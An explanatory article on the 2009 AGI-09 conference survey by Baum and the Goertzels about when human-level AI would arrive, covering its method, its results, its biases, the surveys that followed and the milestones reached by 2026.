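# The 2009 AGI conference survey on when human-level AI will arrive (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011)

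## How the survey was done and what it meant by human-level AI

In March 2009, Seth Baum, Ben Goertzel and Ted Goertzel asked 21 people at the AGI-09 research conference when they expected machines to match human intelligence and when they expected machines to exceed it. AGI-09 was the second annual meeting on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can handle the wide range of mental tasks people can. *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010) summarized the survey for general readers in h+ Magazine. The academic version, *How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011), appeared in the journal *Technological Forecasting and Social Change*. The survey was among the first in which AI researchers attached probabilities to dates.

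Ben Goertzel chaired the conference whose attendees he surveyed, and his AI company, Novamente, was one of its sponsors. In *Roadmap for Artificial General Intelligence* (2009), his report on the event, he admitted that his high opinion of it was rather subjective because he had helped organise it. Baum came from environmental research and held a 2008 fellowship in the human dimensions of global environmental change, according to the Social Science Research Council. Ted Goertzel, Ben's father, was a sociologist at Rutgers University.

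About 100 people came to Arlington, Virginia, for the four-day conference, most of them from universities and some from start-ups and firms such as Google and General Electric. Goertzel, Hitzler and Hutter (2009), in *Proceedings of the Second Conference on Artificial General Intelligence*, complained that most AI researchers had spent decades on "narrow AI", software that shows intelligence only on specific, tightly constrained tasks. Fraud detection and automated trading were typical examples in 2009. A fraud detector may spot stolen cards better than any bank clerk and still be unable to do anything else. AGI researchers wanted to return to the field's original aim of building something with the breadth of a human mind, and AGI-09's *Call For Papers* invited researchers whose work aimed "directly toward the goal" of AGI. The respondents therefore came from a meeting for people who already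 thought the goal worth pursuing, which affects how well their dates represent the opinion of AI researchers at large.

### Earlier polls, and a method from climate science

The authors knew of two earlier polls. One took place in 2006 at AI@50, a Dartmouth College conference marking fifty years since the summer workshop that founded the field. Müller and Bostrom obtained the unpublished results from the organisers for *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). Participants used a wireless voting device to say when, at the earliest, machines would be able to simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence. Of 123 votes, 50 (41%) went to "more than 50 years" and another 50 (41%) to "never". The other 23 were for earlier dates.

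It is not entirely clear who those voters were. Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel described them as a handpicked group of academic AI researchers. Müller, who was there, and Bostrom list many prominent researchers, a set of graduate students and a few theoreticians. AI Impacts, a research project that collects forecasts about AI, relays a warning in *AI@50 Survey* from the researcher Luke Muehlhauser that many respondents were probably students, and that some may have taken "every aspect of human intelligence" to include consciousness. Someone who expected very capable machines but doubted that they could be conscious might well have pressed "never".

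Bruce Klein, a futurist then at Novamente, ran the other poll, an informal online one, in 2007. He asked "When will AI surpass human-level intelligence?" and got 888 replies, roughly half of which gave a date before 2050. AI Impacts notes in *Klein AGI Survey* that the replies came from "friends" of an unspecified kind.

Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel wrote that their results broadly agreed with both polls, since all three showed significant numbers of informed people expecting human-level AI around the middle of the century. That is a fair reading of Klein's poll but a generous one of AI@50, where four in five voters chose a date after 2056 or no date.

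Both polls would also have been flawed whoever had voted, because each person could give only one answer. Someone who saw a 40% chance of human-level AI within fifty years and someone who saw a 1% chance would both have pressed "more than 50 years". To fix this, Baum and the Goertzels used expert elicitation, a structured way of getting probability judgements from specialists on a question that data cannot yet settle. M. Granger Morgan, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University and one of the method's main practitioners, writes in *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation* that it seeks "carefully reasoned judgments", often in the form of probability distributions. He adds that it is not a cheap substitute for doing the science.

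Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel adapted their questionnaire from several earlier elicitations, particularly one published in 2006 by Morgan, Peter Adams and David Keith. That study concerned aerosols, the fine particles in the air that change how much of the sun's energy the Earth keeps. Nobody could measure their total effect precisely, so Morgan and colleagues asked 24 climate and atmospheric scientists for probability distributions over its size. Experts answer separately in this kind of elicitation so that the results show the full range of opinion, including extreme views that people tend to soften in a group.

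The method suits aerosols better than AI. The aerosol effect has a true value at any given moment, in watts per square metre, and all the experts mean the same thing by it. The arrival date of human-level AI depends on what people decide to fund and build, and on what counts as arrival. Respondents can account for uncertainty about funding by giving a wider spread of dates. But the method can't correct for experts having different events in mind, because their probabilities then refer to different things, however carefully each expert has reasoned.

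### The questionnaire

Eleven of the 21 respondents worked in universities: six PhD students, four faculty members and a visiting scholar, all in AI or related fields. Three led research at independent AI organisations and three at information technology organisations. Two were researchers at large corporations, one was a senior administrator at a non-profit, and one was a software patent attorney. All but four said they were actively doing AI research.

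The 21 respondents filled in the form on paper and not anonymously, according to Müller and Bostrom, who list the response rate as unknown. They made up about a fifth of the conference, but there is no record of how many others Baum and the Goertzels approached or who declined. The published charts identify respondents only by number. Baum and the Goertzels needed the names because they emailed each person individual follow-up questions after the standard ones. Eighteen of the 21 answered these, according to Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019) in *Forecasting Transformative AI*. With so few respondents, this second round was perhaps more valuable than the first because it let them explain their reasons.

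The form mainly asked for dates. For each milestone, respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 25%, 75% and 90% chance of its having been reached, plus a single best guess. They did this once assuming that funding would continue as it was, and again assuming that AGI research received an extra $100 billion a year. AI Impacts notes in *AGI-09 Survey* (2014) that, because of a typing error, the extra sum sometimes appeared as $1 billion.

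The error's effect on the results depends on how people read the question. In an April 2010 blog post with the same title as the magazine article, one respondent called $100 billion "a little rich" and took it to mean that money was virtually no obstacle. They thought a well-designed project could almost certainly reach human-level AI in ten years on a total of $2 to $4 billion. For someone with that view, $1 billion a year was already more than enough, so the error would have changed little. Respondents who thought of AGI as a vast engineering effort could have given quite different answers for the two amounts.

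The remaining questions were about what the first AGI would be like and what it would do:

- which technical approach would matter most: formal neural networks, probability theory, uncertain logic (reasoning with statements that are only probably true), evolutionary learning, a large hand-coded store of knowledge, mathematical theory, nonlinear dynamical systems, or an "integrative design" that combines several of these;
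- whether the first AGIs would have a physical body, a virtual one, or next to none, communicating only by text or voice;
- whether AGI would need quantum computing, or even hypercomputing, a hypothetical kind of machine that could solve problems no ordinary computer can solve at all;
- whether a software emulation of a human brain would be conscious;
- how likely a bad outcome for humanity would be if the first AGI to pass the Turing test came from an open-source project, from the United States military, or from a company seeking profit.

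AI Impacts' description of the questionnaire gives the outcome in the risk question as "strongly" negative to humanity, while the magazine article has only "negative". The difference matters because mass unemployment would plainly count as negative but perhaps not as strongly negative. Such risks were a prominent topic at the conference, whose last day was a workshop on the social consequences of AI. The programme for the workshop, *The Future of AI*, included a talk entitled "Unethical but Rule-Bound Robots Would Kill Us All" and another on how people would get an income if AGI did all the jobs.

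### The four milestones

Respondents estimated dates for four achievements more specific than "human-level AI", the term in the titles of both articles. When Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel needed a single event to represent the arrival of human-level AGI, as in the question about risk, they used the Turing test.

In a Turing test, a machine tries to pass as a human in written conversation. The magazine article describes the milestone as carrying on a conversation well enough to pass, but doesn't specify how long the conversation lasts, who judges it or how many judges the machine has to fool. When some respondents asked about this, the authors told them in person to think of a one-hour test rather than a five-minute one, because chatbots might find a way to game the short version. A program can fill five minutes with jokes and changes of subject, but an hour gives the judge time to return to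 an earlier answer and press on it. Only the respondents who asked were told this, so nobody knows which version the others had in mind.

The choice of judges matters at least as much as the time limit. The respondent who wrote the blog post had always assumed that the judges would be versed in psychiatry, brain function and AI, and able to expose a machine quickly. The post suggests that other respondents may have had in mind something closer to ELIZA, a simple 1960s program that convinced some users they were corresponding with a human doctor. An AI could pass with casual judges many years earlier than with experts.

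Later readers disagree about what Baum and the Goertzels meant by the Turing test. Müller and Bostrom say the three assumed that it captures all of human intelligent behaviour and nothing else. AI Impacts concludes that they were thinking of ordinary social conversation, and the evidence better supports this reading. In the journal article, Baum and the Goertzels remarked that one might expect Nobel-level science to take much longer than the ability to hold a social conversation, "as in the Turing Test". That remark would make little sense if passing the test required everything a human mind can do.

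The magazine article describes the third-grade milestone as solving problems as well as a third-grader in an American elementary school, a child of eight or nine. AI Impacts' account of the journal article's results describes it as passing an online third-grade test. The two are not equivalent, because an online test is a fixed set of written questions in subjects like reading and arithmetic. It doesn't measure whether someone can learn a new playground game by watching it or notice that a friend is upset, as a child of that age can. One respondent similarly observed that progress in language processing might be enough to pass the exam without producing an AI as intelligent as the child. Respondents who had the exam in mind therefore had good reason to give earlier dates than those who were thinking of the child.

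The descriptions of the third milestone, Nobel-quality scientific work, make the required level fairly clear, but they do not specify whether the AI must choose the problem itself, how much human colleagues may help, or whether one discovery in one field is enough. The last question matters most for a survey about general intelligence, because a system built for a single scientific problem might make a prize-worthy discovery and still be the kind of narrow AI that the conference had contrasted with general intelligence.

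The last milestone was superhuman intelligence. Chess programs had been superhuman at chess for years by 2009, so the phrase must refer to something general, but it leaves unclear whether the AI has to surpass a typical person or the best specialists, and by how much. A more specific definition, which Bostrom published in 2014 and Müller and Bostrom quote, is an intellect that "greatly exceeds" human performance "in virtually all domains of interest". By that definition, superhuman AI could come long after an AI that outdoes the average adult at most things.

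### How to read the dates

A respondent might give these dates for the Turing test: 2018 at 10%, 2024 at 25%, a best guess of 2035, 2055 at 75% and 2090 at 90%. Each percentage is the chance that a machine will have passed the test by that year. The respondent sees a 15% chance that a machine first passes between 2018 and 2024, which is the difference between the percentages for those years, and a 10% chance that it happens after 2090 or never. If no machine has passed by 2018, the forecast has not failed, because the respondent gave that outcome a 90% chance. If the best guess is the 50% date, it comes 17 years after the 10% date and 55 years before the 90% date. One would expect this asymmetry, because a milestone can be delayed indefinitely but cannot arrive before today.

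Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel summarized a group's answers with the median, which is the middle answer when they are put in order. With 21 respondents, that is the eleventh. Suppose four more people join the invented respondent, and the five 50% dates are 2020, 2028, 2035, 2050 and 2300. The median is 2035. The average is 2087, later than four of the five people expect, because of the one distant date. If that date were 3000 instead, the average would rise to 2227 and the median would stay the same. The average was also later than the median in Müller and Bostrom's own survey, where the 50% dates for human-level AI had a median of 2040 and an average of 2081.

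A median doesn't measure how much respondents agree, since five people who all answered 2035 would have produced the same figure. Each percentage also has its own median, so the group's 10% and 90% dates may come from different people, and the set of dates may not match any one respondent's beliefs.

The survey form never asked for a 50% date. The 50% figures are the respondents' best guesses, which assumes that by "best guess" they meant the year by which the chances were even. They could also have meant the single most likely year, which comes earlier in forecasts with a long tail of late dates. The invented respondent's probability is densest between 2018 and 2024, at 2.5 percentage points a year, so on that reading the best guess would have been about 2021 instead of 2035. AI Impacts checked the individual answers and found one respondent, Participant 17, who seemed to have meant something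 other than the 50% date. The other 20 sets of answers were consistent with a 50% date. This kind of check can catch only clear cases, such as a best guess outside the same person's 25% and 75% dates, and would not reveal a shift of a few years.

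## What the 21 experts answered

Most respondents expected human-level AI within a few decades, but they disagreed about which milestone would come first and how dangerous the result would be. If funding continued as it was, their median dates for passing the Turing test were 2020 for a 10% chance, 2040 for a 50% chance and 2075 for a 90% chance, according to AI Impacts. Müller and Bostrom give 50% dates of 2030 for third-grade level and 2045 for Nobel-quality science.

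The individual best guesses behind these medians varied widely, and the magazine article showed them in a chart. Several readers published counts from the chart in early 2010. The counts in the table come from a February blog post and the April post by one of the respondents, both also called *How Long Till Human-Level AI?*, and from destinyland's summary on the technology site Slashdot, *When Will AI Surpass Human Intelligence?*

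| Milestone | Median 50% date | Best guesses among the 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Third-grade level | 2030 | 8 in ten to twenty years |
| Turing test | 2040 | 9 in ten to twenty years; 15 by the 2040s |
| Nobel-quality science | 2045 | 7 within twenty years |
| Superhuman intelligence | 2045–2049 (worked out below) | 5 within twenty years; 11 by the 2040s; 9 never |

The median date for superhuman AI must fall between 2045 and 2049. Eleven people named a date no later than the 2040s, so the median, which is the eleventh-earliest of the 21 guesses, can't be later than 2049. It also can't be earlier than 2045, the median for Nobel-quality science, because every respondent expected superhuman AI to arrive at the same time as Nobel-quality science or later.

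This median is very fragile, though. If one of those eleven people had said "never", it would have jumped to the date given by the single respondent in neither camp, and if two had, it would have been "never". The group was almost evenly split on whether superhuman AI would happen at all, which a median date in the late 2040s doesn't show.

The nine who said that machines would "never" go beyond the human level are also surprising, since they were attending an AGI conference, as the blog post *when will the computers get radically brilliant?* (2010) points out. Some of them were not sceptics about human-level AI. Only six of the 21 experts did not predict that a machine would pass the Turing test by the 2040s, so at least three of the nine must have predicted it.

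The median estimate for when a machine would pass the Turing test was around 2040, but the most common answer was earlier. Nine of the 21 experts expected a machine to pass in ten to twenty years, or roughly the 2020s, and most of the other answers thinned out over later decades.

Even the most pessimistic respondents gave at least a 10% chance of some milestone being reached within a few decades. Baum and colleagues highlighted this in their abstract, but the condition was easy to meet. A respondent only had to give a 10% chance to whichever of the four milestones they thought easiest, which might have been only passing a school exam.

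### Which milestone comes first

In order of median date, the milestones are third-grade level, the Turing test, Nobel-quality science and superhuman AI. The medians don't show that most respondents expected this order. Suppose three people date the Turing test to 2030, 2040 and 2060, and Nobel-quality science to 2025, 2045 and 2055, respectively. The medians are 2040 and 2045, as in the survey, but two of the three people expect the science to come first.

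The experts agreed little on the order of the milestones, except that superhuman AI would come last or at the same time as another. This is nearly true by definition, since a machine that outdoes people in general should be able to do what people do. Some respondents expected no gap before superhuman AI. By destinyland's count, five of the seven who foresaw Nobel-level AI within twenty years also foresaw superhuman AI in that period. One reason to expect this is that computers already calculate faster and remember more than people, so a machine that caught up in its last weak areas would be ahead overall.

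Baum and the Goertzels were somewhat surprised by the disagreement over the other three milestones. Several respondents argued that Nobel-quality science would be easier for a machine than passing the Turing test, and the magazine article gives their reasons.

They argue that the Turing test rewards resemblance to a person. A machine that multiplies ten-digit numbers instantly or never loses its train of thought will reveal that it isn't human, so to pass, as one respondent put it, it must "skillfully hide such mental superiorities". Another thought that a machine able to pass would need the same kinds of intelligence as one doing Nobel-level work, and would also have to fake human irrationality, imperfection and emotion. If that is right, a machine could not pass the Turing test before it was capable of Nobel-level science.

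The respondent who blogged about the survey argued that people get bored, wander off the task and think about sex, none of which helps anyone make a discovery, so an engineer who wanted to build a scientist could leave these traits out. The magazine article adds that nobody has a compelling reason to spend money on teaching a computer to seem less capable than it is.

I̶t̶

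## How far the answers can be trusted, and what later surveys found

Each of the 21 respondents makes up nearly 5% of the survey, so replacing a few of them with other people at the conference could have changed the results noticeably. If Baum and the Goertzels had picked 21 people at random from all AGI researchers, each would have had an even chance of giving an earlier date than the field's true median, so the number of early answers would vary like the number of heads in 21 coin tosses. Five or fewer heads come up 1.3% of the time, as do five or fewer tails. In the other 97% of samples, the field's median would lie between the sixth-earliest and sixteenth-earliest answers.

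For the Turing test, the sixth-earliest answer fell in the 2020s at the latest and the sixteenth in 2050 or after. For superhuman AI, the sixth came after about 2029 and the sixteenth was "never". Even a random sample of this size would therefore have been weak evidence of what the typical AGI researcher expected. The calculation also allows only for chance in sampling, and no formula corrects for the respondents having chosen to attend AGI-09 and then to fill in the form.

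### Whether AGI researchers expect AGI too soon

Someone who thinks AGI is twenty years away has more reason to work on it than someone who thinks it is two centuries away. In *Selection bias from optimistic experts*, AI Impacts argues that a forecast depends partly on what a person knows about AI and partly on unrelated things, such as how hopeful they are in general. If hopeful people are more likely to enter AI, and the most hopeful of them move into AGI, people in the field will give earlier dates than equally well-informed people picked at random.

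Ben Goertzel had an unusually large stake in the results, because he was trying to build AGI and his company stood to gain if investors and officials thought it was near. Sceptics who knew he would see their names may also have softened their answers a little. But there is no sign that he distorted the results. He and his co-authors reported that nine people said superhuman AI would never come. His stake probably affected the results more through the kind of people his conference attracted.

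AGI researchers may expect AGI soon because they know more about it. Grace (2015) suggests in *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?* that they may also underestimate how long their own projects will take, as most people do. The first explanation would be a reason to give their forecasts extra weight, and the second a reason to expect AGI later than they predict.

In *Group Differences in AI Predictions*, Grace of AI Impacts compared public predictions made since 2000. The median was 2033 among AGI researchers and 2051 among other AI researchers, and about 85% of the AGI researchers gave an earlier date than the median AI researcher. But these figures rest on only 13 statements from AGI researchers and 16 from the others, made over more than a decade. Grace also examined whether the spread of dates in each group could show why the groups differed, and concluded that knowledge, selection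 and overconfidence would all produce much the same pattern.

People who are interested in AI but not expert in it offer a better test, because they should not arrive at the same early dates if inside knowledge explains them. The futurists in AI Impacts' data had a median of 2031, although there were only six of them. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe a larger survey by the computer scientist Toby Walsh, in which 548 readers of an online article about a poker-playing AI gave a median of 2039, compared with 2061 for his AI experts and 2065 for his robotics experts. The readers had no special knowledge, yet their date is almost the same as the AGI-09 respondents' date for the Turing test. This suggests that selection explains much of the earliness of the AGI-09 dates, although the AGI researchers could still have had better reasons for the same answer.

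Gruetzemacher and colleagues found the same divide in their own survey in 2018. They approached people at random at three conferences and got 164 complete responses, 45 from a joint conference on human-level AI in Prague, which included that year's AGI conference, and 119 from two mainstream AI conferences. Respondents estimated when five scenarios would arrive, ranging from AI systems that could together do half of all paid human tasks to a single system that could do 99% of them. After allowing for job, region and gender, the Prague group gave earlier dates for all five. If the researchers used natural logarithms, as is usual, the Prague group expected the hardest scenario in less than half as many years as the others did, and the easiest in about a third fewer years. Chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one for the easiest scenario about 6% of the time.

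The Prague group also gave narrower ranges of dates. Better-informed people would do that, but so would overconfident ones.

Müller and Bostrom found a smaller gap when they surveyed four groups in 2012 and 2013. The median 50% date was 2040 among people from AGI conferences and 2050 among the hundred most-cited AI researchers. The second figure may leave out sceptics, since only 29 of the hundred replied, compared with 65% of the AGI group. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a critic of AI whom they had also invited, refused to answer and called the questionnaire biased and a waste of time. Müller and Bostrom then pressed 28 people who had not replied and got three more answers. Two came from the most-cited group and gave earlier dates than its median, which is mildly reassuring, but two answers are too few to show whether sceptics were missing.

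If the gap in 2009 was between these ten years and the 18 in AI Impacts' data, AI researchers at large would have predicted that AI would pass the Turing test between 2050 and 2058, instead of in 2040. This is an estimate of their opinion, and it is a better forecast than 2040 only if they were better forecasters than the AGI researchers.

### Whether experts can forecast AI at all

Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, who worked at two institutes concerned with the long-term risks of AI, doubted that experts of any kind could predict well when AGI will arrive. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012), they drew on psychological research showing that experts become good judges when a task repeats, when they can break it into parts, and above all when they quickly learn whether they were right. Someone who forecasts AGI gets one attempt and may wait thirty years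 for the result, whereas a weather forecaster finds out the next day.

Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel also distinguished routine work from insight. Managers can often estimate how long a project will take if it needs only money and labour, but nobody knows how to predict when someone will have a new idea. Their example was the Riemann hypothesis, a then unproved conjecture about prime numbers. Mathematicians seldom tried to predict when someone would settle it. If AGI needs insights of this sort, its arrival is at least as hard to predict, because researchers do not even know which insights are missing.

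Armstrong and Sotala backed this up with 95 dated predictions, and reported that experts' predictions looked just like non-experts'. This became the paper's best-known finding, but it was mistaken because they had misread a spreadsheet column, as AI Impacts explains in *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* The column recorded whether a prediction rested on expert authority, not whether the person making it was an expert, so the futurist Ray Kurzweil appeared in both groups. Sotala (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, accepted the correction and pointed out that Grace could find the error only because the data were public.

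The argument about feedback still holds, because it didn't depend on the spreadsheet. In Armstrong's corrected figures, 54% of AGI researchers' predictions were for human-level AI in 10 to 25 years, compared with 27% of other AI researchers' predictions. That range is convenient for AGI researchers, because it makes their work seem urgent but the predictions can't be checked for years. Nine of the 21 people surveyed at AGI-09 made a similar prediction, expecting AI to pass the Turing test in 10 to 20 years.

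The best evidence in favor of such forecasts comes from a survey of machine learning researchers that AI Impacts ran in 2016. It asked about 32 narrow milestones, some of which could be checked within a few years. Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, judged that the researchers had expected about nine to be feasible by early 2023 and that ten were. He gave their forecasts a Brier score of 0.19, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the milestone was feasible and 0 if not. Lower is better, and answering 50% to everything gives 0.25. If the researchers had expected every milestone to take one and a half times as long, or to come correspondingly sooner, they would have scored 0.26 or 0.27.

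This score is respectable but not brilliant. Someone who knew in advance that ten of the 32 would happen, but not which ones, could have given each a 31% chance and scored 0.21. Levermore warns that skill over five years may not carry over to longer periods.

More recent forecasts have done worse, mostly by predicting progress too late. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026), a writer on AI who takes part in a forecasting panel, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress. AI experts had expected slower progress than occurred, and superforecasters, people with outstanding records at predicting world events, had underestimated it by more. Only the heads of AI companies were too optimistic, and only slightly. In a December 2024 survey of more than a thousand AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve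 a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other open problems.

That miss supports Armstrong and Sotala's point about insight. It also complicates the case against the AGI-09 group, because selection may well have made their dates earlier than other researchers' dates, but those other dates seem to have been too late.

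### What later surveys found

In 2011 Ben Goertzel and the writer James Barrat emailed two questions to people who had attended that year's AGI conference. Mills reports in *AGI-11 survey* that 60 of the more than 200 people registered replied. They chose between broad periods for when AGI would arrive, and could define AGI as they liked.

In 2016, 2022 and 2023, AI Impacts instead wrote to everyone who had recently published at leading AI conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the last two surveys and compares them with the first. The 2023 survey drew 2,778 replies, from only 15% of the people contacted. Fewer than 8% of those who replied said they had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human AI would arrive, so enthusiasts did not dominate the survey as they may have in 2009. But this also means that most of the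 answers came from people who had not thought about the question in depth.

The most recent dates come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which repeatedly surveys the same AI experts and superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the results for April and May 2026.

| Survey | Who answered | What they dated | 50% date |
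|---|---|---|---|
| AGI-11, 2011 (Mills) | 60 people from an AGI conference | AGI, however each person defined it | None; nearly half chose "before 2030" |
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 72 people from AGI conferences | AI that does most human professions at least as well as a typical person | 2040 |
| | 43 from a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | Same | 2048 |
| | 26 members of the Greek AI association | Same | 2050 |
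| | 29 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers | Same | 2050 |
| AI Impacts, 2016 | 352 authors from two conferences | AI better and cheaper than people at every task; at every occupation | 2061; 2136 |
| AI Impacts, 2022 (Grace and colleagues) | 738 authors from two conferences | Same | 2060; 2164 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 (Grace and colleagues) | 2,778 authors from five conferences and a journal | Same | 2047; 2116 |
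| Expert panel, April–May 2026 (Forecasting Research Institute) | AI experts; 264 experts and superforecasters answered both this round and the first | AI that beats 90% of professionals at nearly all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost | 2050, if it comes before 2100 |

The dates in the last column are close to the 2040 from AGI-09, but this doesn't show that opinion has hardly moved. The AGI-09 date is for passing the Turing test, and the respondents in the table were dating something else. A machine could pass the test using only text, and at any cost, without being able to wire a house or perform surgery. AI that does every task better and more cheaply than people should come later, perhaps much later.

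The 2023 survey shows how much wording alone can change a forecast. Grace and colleagues asked some researchers when machines would outperform people at every task, and others when machines would do so in every occupation. The researchers' forecasts were 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations, even though an occupation is more or less a set of tasks and the two dates should be close.

Grace and colleagues do not know why the two questions got such different answers. The people asked about occupations had first estimated when four jobs would be automated and named one they thought would be among the last, which may have made the obstacles more vivid. Only the people asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Since two descriptions of nearly the same event can get answers 69 years apart, we cannot infer from the seven years between a Turing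 test in 2040 and "every task" in 2047 whether opinion has changed.

The form of the question also affects the answers. In 2023, half of the researchers gave the year by which they thought success had a given probability, as people had at AGI-09. The other half estimated the probability of success by given years. For the "every task" milestone, the first method gave a 50% date 17 years away, around 2040, and the second gave one 34 years away. The 2047 in the table combines the two. Grace and colleagues calculated it by fitting a curve to each person's answers and then averaging the curves, so it is not a median like the 2009 figures. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both the fitting and the averaging involve judgement calls.

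The panel's 2050 estimate needs the most care because it assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely. On that assumption, the experts saw a 50% chance of AGI by 2050 and a 75% chance by 2065. Without it, the chances fall to about 40% and 60%, which puts the even-odds date in the late 2050s. This is rough, since the medians may come from different people. The experts were also predicting when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists, and such agreement could take a while.

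Comparisons between surveys are safest when the question is the same. Between 2016 and 2022 the "every task" date moved one year earlier, and in the next 14 months, which included the release of ChatGPT, it moved another thirteen years earlier. Forecasts have also moved later: *Forecasting AI Progress* reports that when people from the 2016 survey were asked again in 2019, their combined date went from 2062 to 2076.

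Some forecasts are now much earlier than any in the table. Grace and colleagues note that the median date for AGI on the forecasting website Metaculus fell from 2039 in 2023 to 2031 in 2025. *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, November 2026) reported that some experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as 2027. These are individuals a journalist chose to quote, so the selection problem is at least as bad as at AGI-09.

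### Risk

The risk answers are even harder to compare than the dates, because the 2009 question also covered harms short of catastrophe. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked researchers how likely it was that the long-run effect of AI would be "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median answer was 5% and the average 9%, and 38% put the chance at 10% or more. Someone who expected mass unemployment but no catastrophe could have given a high figure in 2009 and a very low one in 2023. Opinions varied widely in both groups.

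Müller and Bostrom's survey gives a better idea of how AGI conference attendees differ from other researchers. On average, the attendees saw a 24% chance that human-level AI would end in an existential catastrophe, against 8% among the most-cited researchers. They also expected human-level AI sooner. This combination doesn't fit well with the idea that general hopefulness draws people into the field. The attendees may have believed that AI would be very powerful, which makes both early dates and extreme outcomes seem more likely.

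At AGI-11, by contrast, about 85% of respondents said that AGI would be good for humanity. But they could answer only "true" or "false", so someone who saw a one-in-three chance of disaster could reasonably have picked "true".

Worry about the pace of AI seems to have grown since 2023, when 35% of the researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues said slower progress would make them most optimistic about the future. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) describes a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems.

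## Which milestones have been reached since

By December 2026, AI had reached all four milestones on an easy reading of each, but none on the hardest reading. The questionnaire's wording allowed both, so a respondent's predicted dates may look far too late or may not be possible to judge yet, depending on which reading that person had in mind.

| Milestone | Median date in 2009 | Easy reading | Hard reading |
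|---|---|---|---|
| Third-grade level | 2030 | Passing a written exam: reached by about 2023 | Solving any problem an eight-year-old can: not reached |
| Turing test | 2040 | Five minutes with untrained judges: reached in 2025 | An hour or more with expert judges: not shown |
| Nobel-quality science | 2045 | A prize-worthy result from a general-purpose AI with human guidance: reached in 2026 | Choosing and solving such problems alone, in several fields: not reached |
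| Superhuman intelligence | 2045–2049 | Beating a typical adult at most written tests: reached | Beating people at nearly everything: not reached |

### The Turing test

Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, had students and paid online workers exchange text messages with a person and an AI at the same time, then pick which was the human. The 1,023 games lasted up to five minutes each, and the results first came out in March 2025. Interrogators picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human in 73% of its games, well above the 50% expected if they couldn't tell the two apart. They picked ELIZA, a simple 1960s program, in only 23% of its games, so most of them were not just guessing.

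GPT-4.5 did this well only when Jones and Bergen told it to act as an introverted young person who used slang and knew internet culture. When they gave it some background information and told it to convince the interrogator that it was human, it won 36% of its games.

Baum and the Goertzels had told respondents not to think of the five-minute version of the test. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *AI has (sort of) passed the Turing Test*, objected that the bar was artificially low, because a machine that fools many people briefly might not fool a trained judge for hours. Jones and Bergen later ran 396 games of fifteen minutes each. GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4.5, won 59% of its games and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B won 56%, so both passed. LLaMa's results better show the effect of the extra time, because it played in both experiments. It had won 65% of its five-minute games against paid online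 workers. Chance alone would produce a drop that large about 6% of the time, so this is some evidence, though not strong, that longer games are harder for a machine.

In *A Rigorous Turing Test*, Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2026) set no time limit, and their interrogators spotted the AI in 36 of 37 games. When the same kind of game had a man pretending to be a woman, interrogators were right in only 16 of 37. Temtsin and colleagues suggest that short time limits may explain the passes in other experiments. Their data give this little support, since the length of a game made no significant difference to whether interrogators were right, and the average game against the AI lasted 14 minutes, about as long as the ones GPT-5 passed. A likelier explanation is that they used an older model, GPT-4-Turbo, and told it to write formally, in no more than two sentences, with frequent grammatical errors,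 which is a style few students use in chat.

The closest thing to an hour-long test of a recent model comes from Finland. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, had 36 people play in Finnish against ChatGPT 5.2. The games had no time limit and lasted 30 to 100 minutes. The researchers had predicted that the judges would identify the model, because AI companies have much less Finnish than English text to train on. But 17 judges were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided.

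This hour-long test involved less questioning than its length suggests, because each judge asked only about five questions while also answering another player's. Jones and Bergen's fifteen-minute conversations had a median of 22 messages, roughly twice as much questioning. The Finnish result is also compatible with judges who are right two times in three, because there were so few games.

No published test seems to have used the expert judges that one respondent assumed. Knowing more about language models did not make Jones and Bergen's interrogators more accurate, but they were lay people judging by instinct, and instinct can mislead. In Finland, judges who relied on language did worse than chance, often because they took colloquial Finnish as a sign that the writer was human.

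A judge who knew what to look for might do much better. Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, showed people pairs of written answers about short stories, one by a person and one by GPT-5, and asked which was which. People did somewhat better than chance. GPT-5 did far better as a judge, and a simple statistical model using features such as typos and punctuation was right 92.5% of the time. The study tested single answers rather than conversations, but the text contained clues that most people missed, so Marcus may be right about trained judges.

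Machines were easier to identify in speech than in text. The best of the eleven systems in *Human or Machine?* (2026) passed as human 37.8% of the time in English, compared with 86.7% for real speakers. The 2009 milestone probably didn't require speech, since a Turing test normally uses text.

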